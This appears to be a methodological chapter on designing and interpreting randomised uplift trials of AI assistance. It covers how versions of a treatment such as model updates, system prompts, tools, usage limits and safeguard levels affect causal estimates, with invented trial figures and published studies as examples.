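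Unlike a bicycle, a language model is partly random in how it responds, so an adviser might pass in one run of her session and fail in another even if nobody had changed the AI configuration. This need not violate the assumption. VanderWeele (2018), in the *eAppendix for "On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework"*, calls an intervention well defined if each person has a single outcome, or a single distribution of outcomes, under it. An adviser who would pass in 70% of runs has 0.7 in her column. But an update that raises the 0.7 to 0.9 creates a second version of the treatment.

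### What random assignment of access identifies

When versions do affect the outcome, the trial can still estimate something definite. Let K₁ be the version a person would get if assigned to the AI arm, and K₀ the version she would get in the comparison arm. Something settles both before the draw, such as the date of her session, although nobody may know what they are. If everyone had access, the average result would be E[Y(1, K₁)], where E stands for the average over all participants. For the AI arm,

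E[Y | A = 1] = E[Y(1, K₁) | A = 1] = E[Y(1, K₁)].

On the left is the average result on record in the AI arm. The first step uses consistency at the level of versions, which means that a person who gets treatment a in version k has the outcome Y(a, k). The second step uses randomisation. The draw takes no account of which version a person would get or how she would respond to it, so the people in the AI arm are a random sample of all participants in both respects. The same two steps work for the comparison arm, and subtraction gives VanderWeele and Hernán's result for a randomised trial:

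E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(1, K₁)] − E[Y(0, K₀)].

The derivation does not require the versions to be equivalent or recorded. An example with four invented advisers, some with sessions before an update and some with sessions after it, shows what the formula averages.

| Invented adviser | Y(1, old) | Y(1, new) | Y(0) | K₁, the release she would get | Y(1, K₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | old | 1 |
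| F | 0 | 1 | 0 | new | 1 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 0 | old | 0 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 1 | new | 1 |

Three of the four advisers pass with access and one passes without it, so the effect is 50 percentage points. The effect would be 25 points if all four had the old release and 75 if all four had the new one. G fails with access only because her session comes before the update. Moving her session to after the update would raise the "effect of access" from 50 points to 75 without any change in the assistant or the advisers.

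Sometimes people need an average over versions of a treatment. VanderWeele and Hernán give the example of an operation performed by surgeons of unequal skill. A patient who can't choose the surgeon needs to know the average over surgeons. So does a health service comparing surgery with radiotherapy, because its best surgeon can't do every operation. VanderWeele and Hernán call a treatment in a specified version a "regime", and a treatment together with the unknown rule that assigns versions a "policy". Randomising access identifies the effect of the policy in force during the trial.

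The comparison arm can contain versions too. Suppose 10 of its 200 advisers used a specialist tax database and 7 of them passed, compared with 73 of the other 190. If the database would bring any adviser's pass rate to 70%, giving it to everyone would work better than giving everyone the assistant, even though the trial shows a 12-point uplift from access to the assistant. A rarely used version of the alternative could outperform every version of the treatment, so VanderWeele and Hernán warn that "better on average than control" always refers to the current way of allotting versions.

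Paskov and colleagues list a mid-study update as a threat to construct validity, which is the match between what a study does and what it claims to study. They list uneven exposure to versions as a threat to internal validity, which concerns whether a study identifies a causal effect at all. The second label is too severe for a trial that randomises access. Uneven exposure changes which effect the trial estimates, but it does not bias the estimate of the average effect of the mix of versions participants used.

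### How participants come to have different versions

Whether a trial can also identify the effects of separate versions depends on how the versions reach people.

| How the version is settled | What the trial identifies | What is confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment within the AI arm | The effect of the mixture and, with records, of each version | Nothing |
| Each participant's choice | The effect of access with free choice | The effect of a version, with differences between the people who choose it |
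| An update that reaches everyone on one date | The effect of the mixture, and the uplift before and after the date | The update, with anything else that changed the uplift at about the same time |
| Different enrolment dates for the two arms | No effect, unless the dates overlap and the analysis adjusts for them | Access, with version and everything else that varies by date |

The supplier may assign versions at random without the organisers' knowledge, for instance when it tests a new release on half of its users. Suppose 100 advisers in the AI arm get each release, and 46 pass with the old one and 58 with the new one. Comparing each group with the whole comparison arm, where 40% pass, gives uplifts of 6 and 18 points. The 12-point difference between the two groups is an unbiased estimate of what the new release adds. Without records of who had which release, the organisers can estimate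 only the overall uplift, which by coincidence is also 12 points.

Statisticians have tried to recover unrecorded versions from the pattern of outcomes. Yoshikawa and Kawano (2026), in *Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, fit a model in which the outcomes within each treatment group come from several overlapping distributions. To treat these distributions as versions, they must assume that each one corresponds to a real form of the treatment and that participants' measured characteristics account for who got which version. They also use bell-shaped distributions for the outcome. These are strong assumptions, and the invented trial provides even less information. Its pass rate of 52% could come from any pair of rates that averages 52%, so pass and fail marks alone cannot separate two releases.

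If participants choose their own version, the estimate of the overall effect is still valid, but comparisons between versions can be badly wrong. Suppose the assistant has a fast mode and a slow mode that reasons for longer, and 100 advisers in the AI arm choose each. Sixty pass in the slow mode and 44 in the fast mode. The comparison arm's pass rate is 40%, so the slow mode seems to add 20 points and the fast mode only 4. But suppose the advisers who prefer the slow mode are more careful, and 50% of them would have passed without assistance, compared with 30% of the others. The real gains are then 10 points for those who chose the slow mode and 14 for those who chose the fast one. The comparison arm contains both kinds of adviser, but nobody there chose a mode, so the organisers can't tell them apart.

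The organisers could compare the modes themselves by assigning them at random. Otherwise they would have to measure, before the draw, everything that affects both the choice of mode and the result, and they could never be certain they had measured it all. Schwartz and colleagues treat non-compliance as another violation of SUTVA, since an adviser who never opens the assistant has in effect chosen a version of access.

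### An update during the invented trial

Suppose the organisers of the invented trial enrol advisers in pairs and randomly assign one member of each pair to each arm. After 120 of the 200 pairs have finished, the supplier updates the assistant. The organisers notice the update and record its date.

| Period | AI arm passes | Comparison arm passes | Uplift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update, 120 pairs | 55 (45.8%) | 48 (40%) | 5.8 points | −7 to 18 |
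| After the update, 80 pairs | 49 (61.3%) | 32 (40%) | 21.3 points | 6 to 36 |
| Whole trial, 200 pairs | 104 (52%) | 80 (40%) | 12.0 points | 2 to 22 |

The overall uplift is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of pairs: 0.6 × 5.8 + 0.4 × 21.3 ≈ 12. If recruitment had been slower and the update had come after 40 pairs, the same pass rates would have produced an overall uplift of about 18 points.

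The first interval includes zero and the second doesn't, so it is tempting to conclude that the update turned a useless assistant into a useful one. That conclusion requires a test of the gap between the two uplifts, which is 21.25 − 5.83 ≈ 15.4 points. Its standard error combines the chance variation in all four pass rates:

√(0.458 × 0.542/120 + 0.40 × 0.60/120 + 0.613 × 0.387/80 + 0.40 × 0.60/80) ≈ 0.10, or 10 points.

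The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −4 to 35 points, so the trial cannot show either that the update mattered or that it was harmless. If the true gap were 15.4 points, a trial of this size would detect it only about one time in three. An 80% chance would require roughly 660 pairs.

They could get a more precise estimate by ignoring the comparison arm and comparing the AI arm's pass rates before and after the update. The difference is again 15.4 points, but its standard error is only 7.1, so the interval, from about 1.5 to 29 points, excludes zero. The extra precision comes from assuming that the later advisers were no more capable than the earlier ones and that the task had become no easier. The comparison arm's pass rate stayed at 40%, but this supports the assumption only weakly, because chance could hide a change of up to 14 points in either direction.

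Even a clear gap between the two uplifts would not prove that the update caused it. The comparison arm accounts for changes that affect everyone's results equally, such as an easier set of examiners, but not for other changes in how much people gain from an assistant. For example, the later advisers might have been more used to chatbots, or the supplier might have improved its start-up guide in the same week as the update.

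Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* that an effect can vary between runs of the same study on the same people, and that the data from a single trial can't separate this variation from other kinds. The 2-to-22 interval is for the effect in the weeks when the trial ran. It doesn't account for how much the effect would differ if the organisers repeated the trial the following spring with whatever the supplier offered then.

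The organisers still have to decide what to report. In *Causal inference with two versions of treatment*, Hasegawa, Deshpande and colleagues (2018) suggest giving two intervals that rest on different assumptions. They studied whether playing football in high school had harmed men's memory by the ages of 65 and 72, comparing 591 players with 1,290 men who had played neither football nor another contact sport. The control condition had two versions, because some controls had played baseball or another non-collision sport and others had played no sport at all. The main analysis used everyone and gave an interval of −0.31 to 0.10 words on a ten-word recall test. The method adds a second interval, designed to contain both effects if the two versions differ, without widening the first.

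Hasegawa and colleagues developed their method for constant effects on continuous outcomes, but a simple version also works for pass rates. The span from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end of the two period intervals, −7 to 36 points, contains both uplifts with a probability of at least 95%. It can miss the smaller uplift only if that uplift's own interval lies too high, which happens 2.5% of the time, and the larger only if its interval lies too low, which is equally likely. The organisers would then report 2 to 22 points if the update made no difference, and −7 to 36 points as a range for both releases if it did. They should not drop the second interval just because the test found no significant gap. Failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that the versions are equivalent, especially when the test had a one-in-three chance of detecting one.

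### Arms enrolled at different dates

Without the pairs, the invented trial could have had a worse problem. Suppose that licences arrive late, so the draw puts only 80 of the first 240 advisers in the AI arm, and the organisers make up the numbers with 120 of the last 160. The update comes between the two groups, and the pass rates within each group are the same as before. The AI arm now passes 55% of the time overall, because most of its members had the new release, and the raw uplift is 15 points instead of 12.

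Date affects both who gets access and which release they get, so it is what VanderWeele and Hernán call a common cause of treatment and version. They show that an analysis must adjust for such causes even if they have no other effect on the outcome. To adjust for date, the organisers compute the uplift within each period and average the results, weighting each period by its share of all 400 advisers. This brings the estimate back to 12 points.

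The raw estimate of 15 points correctly estimates the effect on the people who got access, 60% of whom had the new release. It is wrong only for the full group of 400 advisers, 60% of whom had sessions before the update. VanderWeele and Hernán prove that estimating the effect on the treated requires no adjustment for common causes of treatment and version, provided the comparison condition has only one version.

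If the entire comparison arm works in March and the entire AI arm in September, no adjustment can help, because the two arms have no dates in common. The difference in pass rates would combine the effect of access with the effects of the new release, any change in the tax rules and any difference between spring and autumn recruits. Reusing the comparison arm of last year's trial to save money creates the same problem.

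### Amounts that add up unlike parts

So far access has been something people either have or lack. Researchers may also want to relate results to an amount of AI use, such as hours, prompts or the number of features switched on. They commonly fit the regression

Y = α₀ + α₁D + e,

where D is the amount, e is the remaining variation, and they read α₁ as the effect of one more unit. Caetano, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment*, show that this reading can fail even with random assignment if D adds up parts with different effects. A child who does music and sport has one more activity than a child who only does homework, but she also does less homework. Caetano and colleagues call such a comparison incongruent, because the total rises while one of its parts falls.

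Suppose 40% of advisers pass without help. A document library adds 20 percentage points to the pass rate, a drafting tool adds 2 and web search adds 2. The organisers randomly divide advisers into three groups and give the first no components, the second the library, and the third the drafting tool and web search. The pass rates are 40%, 60% and 44%. Going from one component to two seems to lower the pass rate by 16 points, although every component raises it. The difference is 2 + 2 − 20 = −16, so the library's effect has a negative weight.

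The weights are not unique either. You can go from the library to the other two components by adding and removing components in different orders, and if the components interact, each order gives a different sum of effects for the same −16. Both problems become much more common as the number of components grows.

Comparisons with the group that had no components remain meaningful. The second group gained 20 points and the third gained 4, and each figure is the effect of a bundle that people received. These comparisons cannot be incongruent, because only one combination adds up to zero and no other combination contains less of any component. When researchers have no data on the components, Caetano and colleagues recommend contrasts that avoid marginal steps. With such data, researchers can instead restrict the analysis to congruent comparisons. In Caetano and colleagues' application, on children's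 weekly hours of homework, lessons and sport, incongruent comparisons carried at least 30 to 40% of the weight in some estimates. Excluding them roughly doubled the estimated effects on children's skills.

An index that combines different items can also mislead when the effect of one item is reported as the effect of the whole index. VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, discusses a study of 76,362 nurses that related heart disease to an index of social integration. The quarter of nurses with the highest scores had a 21% lower rate of heart disease than the quarter with the lowest. But of the four items in the index, only frequent attendance at religious services had a clear association with the disease. The associations for marriage, close friends and community groups were all near zero. Similarly, a result for an index of "intensity of AI use" that counted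 prompts, uploads and web searches could be due to only one of them.

Hidden differences in the treatment can also look like differences between people. If novices gain more from an assistant than experts do, this may be because novices let it draft whole answers while experts use it only to check references. The two groups would then have received different treatments, and experts who used the assistant as the novices did might benefit just as much, or be harmed.

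### Sensitivity analysis for unrecorded versions

Organisers sometimes suspect that versions mattered but have no record of them. Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, provide a way to calculate how much the answer would change under different guesses. For each person they distinguish the probability of success when the treatment comes about as it did in the study (p₁ with the treatment, p₀ without) from the probability when someone sets the treatment by the intended intervention (q₁ and q₀). Their bias parameter, written B here to avoid confusion with K₁ and K₀, is the average over all participants of

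(p₁ − q₁) − (p₀ − q₀),

and it follows directly that

effect of the intended intervention = effect in the study − B.

In a large randomised trial, the difference between the arms estimates the effect in the study, so B is the only quantity researchers have to guess. In an observational study, they would first have to allow for ordinary confounding, which would give them a range of values from which to subtract B.

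Knaeble and colleagues give the example of a randomised trial of a Covid-19 vaccine, in which 8 of 21,728 vaccinated people fell ill, compared with 162 of 21,720 people who got a placebo. The participants did not know which they had received, so Knaeble and colleagues take B to be about zero. If the participants had known, the vaccinated might have taken more risks and the others might have washed their hands more. Each arm would then have received a hidden version of its treatment: vaccination plus awareness of it, or no vaccination plus extra caution. As support, they cite an open-label phase "of the same trial" in which the vaccine's effectiveness was no longer apparent, but the trial they reference tested a different vaccine, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

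A trial of AI access has no placebo of this kind, since people can tell whether they have a working chatbot. In the invented trial, advisers who lost the draw may have been disappointed and tried less hard. Suppose 45% of them would have passed in an ordinary working week without an assistant, rather than the 40% observed. Suppose also that novelty made the AI arm work harder, and only 50% would have passed in ordinary use, rather than 52%. Then B is (52 − 50) − (40 − 45) = 7 points. Subtracting it lowers the uplift from 12 points to 5 and shifts the 95% interval from (2, 22) to (−5, 15), and a B of 12 points would reduce the uplift to zero.

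Only some effects of awareness belong in B. Disappointment at losing a draw does, because it occurs only in the trial. But staff at a firm that buys licences will know that they have them, so any lasting change in how carefully they work is part of the treatment the firm is considering.

The method's weakness is that B comes from judgement. In two observational examples, on golf and on drug use, Knaeble and colleagues argue for values of B just large enough that the association might not be causal, and a determined sceptic could do this to almost any result. The organisers of a trial would do better to report the value of B at which their conclusion would change and let readers decide whether it is believable. A 3-point bias would be easy to imagine, but a 12-point bias would require much more disappointment and novelty than most people would expect in a three-hour session.

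### Whether a mixture has an effect

Some epidemiologists hold that a causal question has a clear answer only if it compares well-defined interventions. Schwartz and colleagues are close to this position, citing the statistician Paul Holland's slogan "no causation without manipulation". They conclude that the effect of cycling in their example cannot be precisely defined if the researchers leave out the terrain. By this standard, "access to AI assistance" has no effect to estimate until someone specifies which assistant, with what settings and for what use.

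Applied fully, the strict view would leave very little to study, because one could always ask for more detail, down to the wording of each adviser's first prompt. Schwartz and colleagues accept that every study violates the assumption to some extent, and that the more narrowly researchers define a treatment, the less the result applies to anything else. For randomised trials, VanderWeele and Hernán's result also directly answers the strict view, because it shows that the ordinary estimate is the effect of a definite policy, even if nobody can list the versions of the treatment it includes.

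Sometimes the treatment is itself a rule for choosing among several options. *Causal inference with multiple versions of treatment and application to personalized medicine* (Béal and Latouche, 2020) studies algorithms that recommend a cancer drug based on a patient's genetic profile. The treatment is the rule for choosing drugs, so patients who follow it receive the same treatment even if they get different drugs. The paper proposes comparing the rule with a single standard treatment, with doctors' own choices among the same drugs, and with a random choice among them. An assistant that passes each question to whichever of several models seems most suitable would be a treatment of the same kind. Holding the model constant would remove the choice between models, which is the feature a buyer would want to test.

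*Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, reports a more sweeping reply from a conference talk, in which Spiegelman called SUTVA "mostly not necessary for valid causal estimation and inference most of the time". The blogger agrees, arguing that researchers can now model the influence of one participant on another, and that real outcomes are partly random anyway. Neither argument fully addresses different versions of the treatment. Randomness in each adviser's result is harmless if its distribution stays the same, but an update changes the distribution.

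In a trial that randomises access, the mixture of versions does have an effect, and the strict view is wrong to deny it. But that effect is useful only if the mixture will occur again. VanderWeele's later paper notes that if the versions are unknown, nobody could run the trial that the estimate describes. Next year's patients will face roughly the same range of surgeons as this year's, and next year's advisers will probably divide themselves between the fast and slow modes much as this year's did, so the organisers can reasonably average over such versions. But no firm will again give 60% of its advisers the old release and 40% the new one, so the 12-point estimate applies only to a policy that ended with the trial. A firm that buys now will get the new release, and its best estimate is the less precise 21 points from the last 80 pairs.

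## Specifying the AI system: model, settings, system prompt, tools and safeguards

A firm that wants the 21-point gain from the last 80 pairs of the invented trial has to buy the assistant those advisers used. A product name doesn't identify that assistant, so the organisers need to describe each of its components and decide which ones to make the same for everyone in the AI arm.

| Component | What to record | What to fix |
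|---|---|---|
| Provider and snapshot | Company, route of access (chat product, programming interface or reseller), exact model identifier | One dated snapshot, not an alias such as "latest" |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Temperature, reasoning level, maximum length of a reply, and who can change them | The product's defaults, unless the question is about elicitation |
| System prompt | The full text, plus any standing instructions that participants can add | One text for everyone |
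| Context and memory | How much text the model receives, what the software drops when a conversation gets too long, what it carries over between sessions | New accounts, with memory on for everyone or off for everyone |
| Tools and retrieval | Each tool and its settings, and the date of any document library | The list of tools and a copy of the library |
| Interface | Device, screenshots, and features for uploading, copying and checking sources | One interface |
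| Usage limits | Caps on messages or hours, and what happens at the cap | The caps that real users would face |
| Safeguards | Filters, refusals and any special permission from the provider | One level, chosen to suit the decision |
| Routing and fallback | Which models can answer, and what triggers a switch | One model, or the product's normal routing for everyone |

The organisers' control over these details depends on how they access the system. Through a programming interface (API), they write the system prompt, choose the model snapshot and decide which tools to connect. In a consumer chat product, the provider makes most of these choices and may not disclose them. But a custom page built on the API may be unlike anything the firm's staff would use. If the study is meant to inform a purchase, the organisers should usually test the product as sold and record whatever details of its configuration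 they can see. If they want to know what one component does, they need the API.

### The model and its settings

A model name can refer to more than one release. In 2023, for example, OpenAI offered several dated releases under the name GPT-4. An alias points to whichever release the provider currently recommends, so two participants who use the same alias a week apart may get different models. The organisers should record the full identifier given in the provider's documentation or in the data returned with each reply.

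Evidence that the choice of model changes what people achieve is more limited than one might expect. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave law students GPT-4 for realistic legal work in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The students worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. A later trial with newer tools found clear gains in quality on four of six assignments. The newer models may well explain the difference, but the assignments also differed.

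*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in effects between platforms or between model versions, even though GPT-4 outperforms GPT-3.5 on tests of reasoning. One explanation it offers is that the teaching tasks rarely needed more than the older model could do. The finding is weak evidence that models are interchangeable, since the pooled studies also differed in their students, tasks and prompts. A trial can test this for its own task by randomly assigning participants in the AI arm to one of two models.

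Sampling settings control how the software picks each piece of a reply. The model gives every possible next piece i a score sᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. If there are only two candidates and their scores differ by 1, the software picks the better one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. As T approaches zero, that share approaches 100%. Some providers don't let users change the temperature of their reasoning models, in which case the organisers can only record that the setting couldn't be changed.

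This randomness affects whether a participant sees a correct answer. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, asked a GPT-4 maths tutor for the answer to each of 57 practice problems ten times, starting afresh each time. On average, 51% of its answers were correct, and the error rate varied greatly between problems.

Setting the temperature to zero would be risky in the invented trial, which has only one client case, even though it would make replies nearly repeatable. Suppose the assistant gets the case right in half of its replies at the default temperature. If all 200 advisers in the AI arm ask the same plain question, about 100 of them will see a correct answer. At a temperature of zero, nearly all of them will see the same answer, and the uplift will depend on whether it is correct. The 95% interval doesn't cover this risk. In practice, advisers would word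 their questions differently, which would reduce the problem, and using several cases would reduce it further.

A higher reasoning setting often helps with hard questions, but it also makes people wait longer for answers, which matters in a three-hour session. If participants can change the setting, each setting they choose is another version of the treatment. The organisers should keep the default if they are studying the product as sold, and can raise the setting if they are studying what the model could contribute at its best.

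### One model with two system prompts

Some of the best evidence that a system prompt can change a trial's result comes from a high school in Turkey. In autumn 2023, Bastani and colleagues ran four 90-minute maths sessions for nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes across grades 9 to 11. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

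The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. The comparison classes had their textbooks and notes. The other classes also had laptops with one of two versions of a chat tutor, GPT Base or GPT Tutor. Both versions used GPT-4 and the same chat page, and students could not see the system prompt in either.

The GPT Base prompt contained the problem and directed the model to help the student solve it and to follow the student's instructions carefully. Students mostly asked for the answer and usually got it. The GPT Tutor prompt directed the model to ask for the student's own work first, give hints in small steps and never reveal the full solution. It also contained the correct solution, common student mistakes and advice on responding to them, all written by teachers.

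| Arm | Effect on practice score | Effect on exam score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +0.137 (48% higher) | −0.054 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | +0.361 (127% higher) | −0.004 (about 1% lower) |

Scores run from 0 to 1, and the comparison classes averaged 0.284 in practice and 0.321 in the exam. The published standard errors give a 95% interval for the effect on exam scores of about −0.10 to −0.01 for GPT Base and −0.03 to 0.02 for GPT Tutor. Both prompts helped students while they had the tutor, but only GPT Base made them do worse without it. If the report had described both arms as "practice with a GPT-4 tutor", readers could not have explained the difference. The journal version (2025) has a more exact title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

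The experiment can't show which part of the prompt made the difference, because GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the correct solutions. Its advantage in practice combines three unknown quantities:

0.361 − 0.137 = 0.224 = (effect of withholding answers) + (effect of supplying solutions) + (interaction of the two)

Bastani and colleagues also related students' scores on each problem to how often GPT Base got that problem wrong. On problems where it made no errors, the estimated effect on practice scores was +0.362 for GPT Base and +0.337 for GPT Tutor, so most of GPT Tutor's advantage in practice probably came from the supplied solutions. GPT Base's logical errors had no detectable effect on scores for the matching exam questions. The researchers conclude that students were copying answers without learning from them, which suggests that withholding answers protected the exam scores.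 Both inferences are tentative because the researchers did not randomise the error rates, and models tend to err on harder problems. The effects of supplying solutions and withholding answers could be separated by adding two arms, one that withheld answers without having the solutions and one that had the solutions but gave answers freely.

Access to AI doesn't always harm later unaided work. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a randomised trial with about 100 law students in which using AI at first did not reduce their later understanding of the legal principles. The students, tasks and tools all differed from those in the study in Turkey, so the two results don't conflict.

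Bastani and colleagues printed example prompts in full, and other researchers should do the same. The example GPT Tutor prompt is for a question about parallel lines, but it describes the lesson as one on conditional propositions, a topic in logic. The mistake may have been harmless, but readers could not have found it from a summary such as "the tutor gave hints". When a provider keeps its system prompt secret, the trial's organisers can still record the product, the subscription and the date, and turn off any setting that lets participants add their own standing instructions.

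### Retrieval and other tools

Tools can change both the information available to a model and what a user can check. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two products with upper-level law students. One was o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The other was Vincent AI, a legal research product from vLex that uses retrieval-augmented generation. This adds passages from a legal library to the model's input, and the user can then look up the source.

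As Law Quadrangle (2025) describes the design, 127 students each completed six assignments, two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. The draw put each student into one of three rotations, so every assignment had some students in each condition. Law professors graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) gives these results from the working paper:

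| Compared with no AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of six assignments | 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
| Time saved, on five of six assignments | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Hallucinations (invented cases or facts) in all the work | 11 | 3 |

According to the working paper's abstract, students using Vincent had roughly as many hallucinations in their work as students without AI. The abstract also reports significant gains in productivity (quality divided by self-reported minutes of work) of 38% to 115% with Vincent and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. The 2026 abstract gives 50% to 130% for the two together.

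The two products in the trial differed in their underlying model as well as in retrieval. vLex had built Vincent on GPT-4o, according to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry and colleagues, 2024). Vincent also had its own interface and suggested ready-made prompts based on the task and the documents a student uploaded. Any of these could have contributed to the differences in results, so the results do not establish that reasoning improved the analysis or that retrieval prevented hallucinations.

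This doesn't matter to a law firm choosing between the two products, because it would buy either one whole. But the registration also describes a broader aim, to learn how much scaffolding adds to a model, and that would have required an arm with GPT-4o alone to compare with Vincent. The registration also shows why exact identifiers matter. It calls OpenAI's model "o1" in some places and "o1-preview" in others, although OpenAI released these as separate models. Both existed by the time the team registered the trial in December 2024, after the students had finished.

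For a retrieval tool, the organisers should record which library it searched, the library's date, how many passages it passed to the model, and whether the user or the software decided when to search. They can keep a copy of a document library but not of the whole web, so if the assistant can search the web, they should save the pages it retrieved. The same question may lead to different pages a month later.

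### Context, memory and scaffolding

A model can only use the text it receives, which the scaffolding determines. When a conversation exceeds the length limit, one product may drop the oldest messages, while another may replace them with a summary. An adviser who pasted in the client's file at the start could then get advice that doesn't take the file into account, without any warning on the screen. The study report should therefore state the limit and what the software does when a conversation reaches it.

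If participants use their own accounts, an assistant with memory between sessions may already have stored details of their work and preferences, so each participant gets a slightly different assistant. If several participants share an account, one person's notes may turn up in another's answers. The outcome for one adviser would then depend on what other advisers had typed, which the table of potential outcomes assumes does not happen. New individual accounts prevent both problems. In a long trial of everyday work, however, memory may be one of the product's main benefits, and turning it off would remove part of what the firm is paying for.

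A recent benchmark result shows how much a model's score can depend on the harness, the scaffolding that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can solve interactive puzzle environments, all of which humans can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores for Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models.

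No human user took part in either test, so the 37-point gap does not measure uplift. In a trial with people, the gap could be much smaller, since users can make up for part of what the harness does by reminding the model what it has already tried. It could also remain large if users don't notice that the model has lost track. Either way, "GPT-6 Astra" alone would not adequately describe the treatment.

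### Interface, usage limits and automatic switching

The interface affects what people ask for and what they can do with the reply. An adviser who can upload a client's file may get advice on that client, while one who has to retype the details may ask a general question. Neither the Turkish trial nor the law-student trial varied the interface separately, so its effect can't be estimated from them. The Turkish trial did keep the interface the same for GPT Base and GPT Tutor, which differed only in the prompt. Its comparison with textbooks is harder to interpret, because the comparison classes didn't get laptops. A few screenshots in a report's appendix often show the interface more clearly than a long description.

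Usage limits can remove part of the treatment from the people who use it most. Suppose the standard licence in the invented trial allows 40 messages in three hours, and 60 of the 200 advisers in the AI arm reach this cap with an hour left. Those 60 have had only two hours of assistance. The organisers should keep the cap if the firm's licence would have the same one, because using research accounts without a cap may lead them to overestimate the uplift from the product on sale. They should also check whether any free access from suppliers matches that product. OpenAI and vLex both gave the law students free access, and a buyer would want to know which paid subscription it corresponded to.

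When users reach their usage limit, some products block them and others switch them to a smaller model. A product may also choose a model for each question. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router sent some questions to a fast model and others to a model that reasons for longer, and users who reached their limits were switched to smaller versions. Two advisers who both selected "GPT-5" could therefore have received answers from different models.

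If the decision is about one model, the organisers should call that model directly and set the software to show an error when the model is unavailable. A silent fallback to another model would keep the session running but change the treatment. If the decision is about the product, they should leave routing on and record which model answered, where the provider reveals it.

### Safeguards

Providers can offer one model with different safeguards to different users. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in 2026, are the same model with two levels of safeguards. A trial report that named only the underlying model would not show which version participants used, even though the more restricted version might refuse some of their questions.

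The organisers should record each kind of safeguard separately. "Safeguards on" or "safeguards off" is too vague, because switching off the filters (also called classifiers) leaves the model's trained refusals in place, and providers may also restrict some features to approved accounts. The organisers should also record what participants see when a safeguard is triggered, because a clear refusal leads people to rephrase or look elsewhere, whereas a vague, weakened answer may mislead them.

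The right level of safeguards depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. To learn what the public product adds, researchers should leave its safeguards on. To estimate how much harm could follow if someone got round the safeguards or stole the model, they should remove as many as they can. The difference between the two estimates shows how much the safeguards reduce uplift, but only if the same trial randomly assigns people to both levels. Researchers may need the provider's permission to remove safeguards, and they may not be able to publish everything about the result. Paskov and colleagues note that published uplift studies often leave out key details of their methods for safety reasons. Researchers could still publish which kinds of safeguard were off while withholding the prompts.

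Safeguards can also affect harmless work. Suppose the client in the invented trial has an offshore trust, and a filter against tax evasion blocks many questions about it. If 52% of advisers pass with the filter and 60% would pass without it, the uplift is 12 points for the product as sold and 20 without the filter. The supplier could later raise the uplift by 8 points by adjusting the filter, without changing the model.

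### A published specification: the biology trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, contains one of the more detailed published descriptions of a treatment. The trial tested 153 people with little or no laboratory experience over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five laboratory tasks without human guidance, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone.

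The intervention section defines the treatment as "access to LLMs with LLM training and the internet", compared with the internet alone. But according to the participants section, everyone received the same four-hour training in using language models before randomisation, so the training wasn't part of the difference between the arms. The trial therefore measures the effect of access among people who had all been trained.

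The study defines access much more clearly. Participants in the AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, switch between them and use several at once. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the Gemini 2.5 series, and o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and other GPT-4 models. The researchers chose the three companies because their models did best on relevant biology benchmarks, and blocked all other language models to reduce variation in the strength of the treatment. Participants also got new models from these companies as they were released, with GPT-5 added from session 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 from session 35.

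Participants in both arms used study-supplied laptops and smartphones with a custom homepage, and could use their assigned resources only during sessions. Two tables list the permitted websites and models, with reasons. Everyone could use search engines, video sites, scientific databases and online textbooks. They could read forums but not post, and could not use email or messaging, so nobody could get live help from a person. In the "internet only" comparison arm, firewalls on the devices and the network blocked known AI tools, including AI summaries in search results.

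The section is less complete about the AI configuration.

| Component | What the intervention section and its tables specify | What someone repeating the trial would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Three companies, the main model families, dates of two additions | Dated snapshots |
| Settings | Nothing | Reasoning levels, and whether participants could change them |
| System prompt and memory | Nothing | The prompts, or the names of the chat products; whether memory was on |
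| Tools | Separate access to the web | Whether the models could search the web or run code |
| Interface | Study devices and a custom homepage | The chat pages that participants saw |
| Usage limits | Study hours only | Any caps on messages, and any fallback at the cap |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off | Whether the models still refused some requests |

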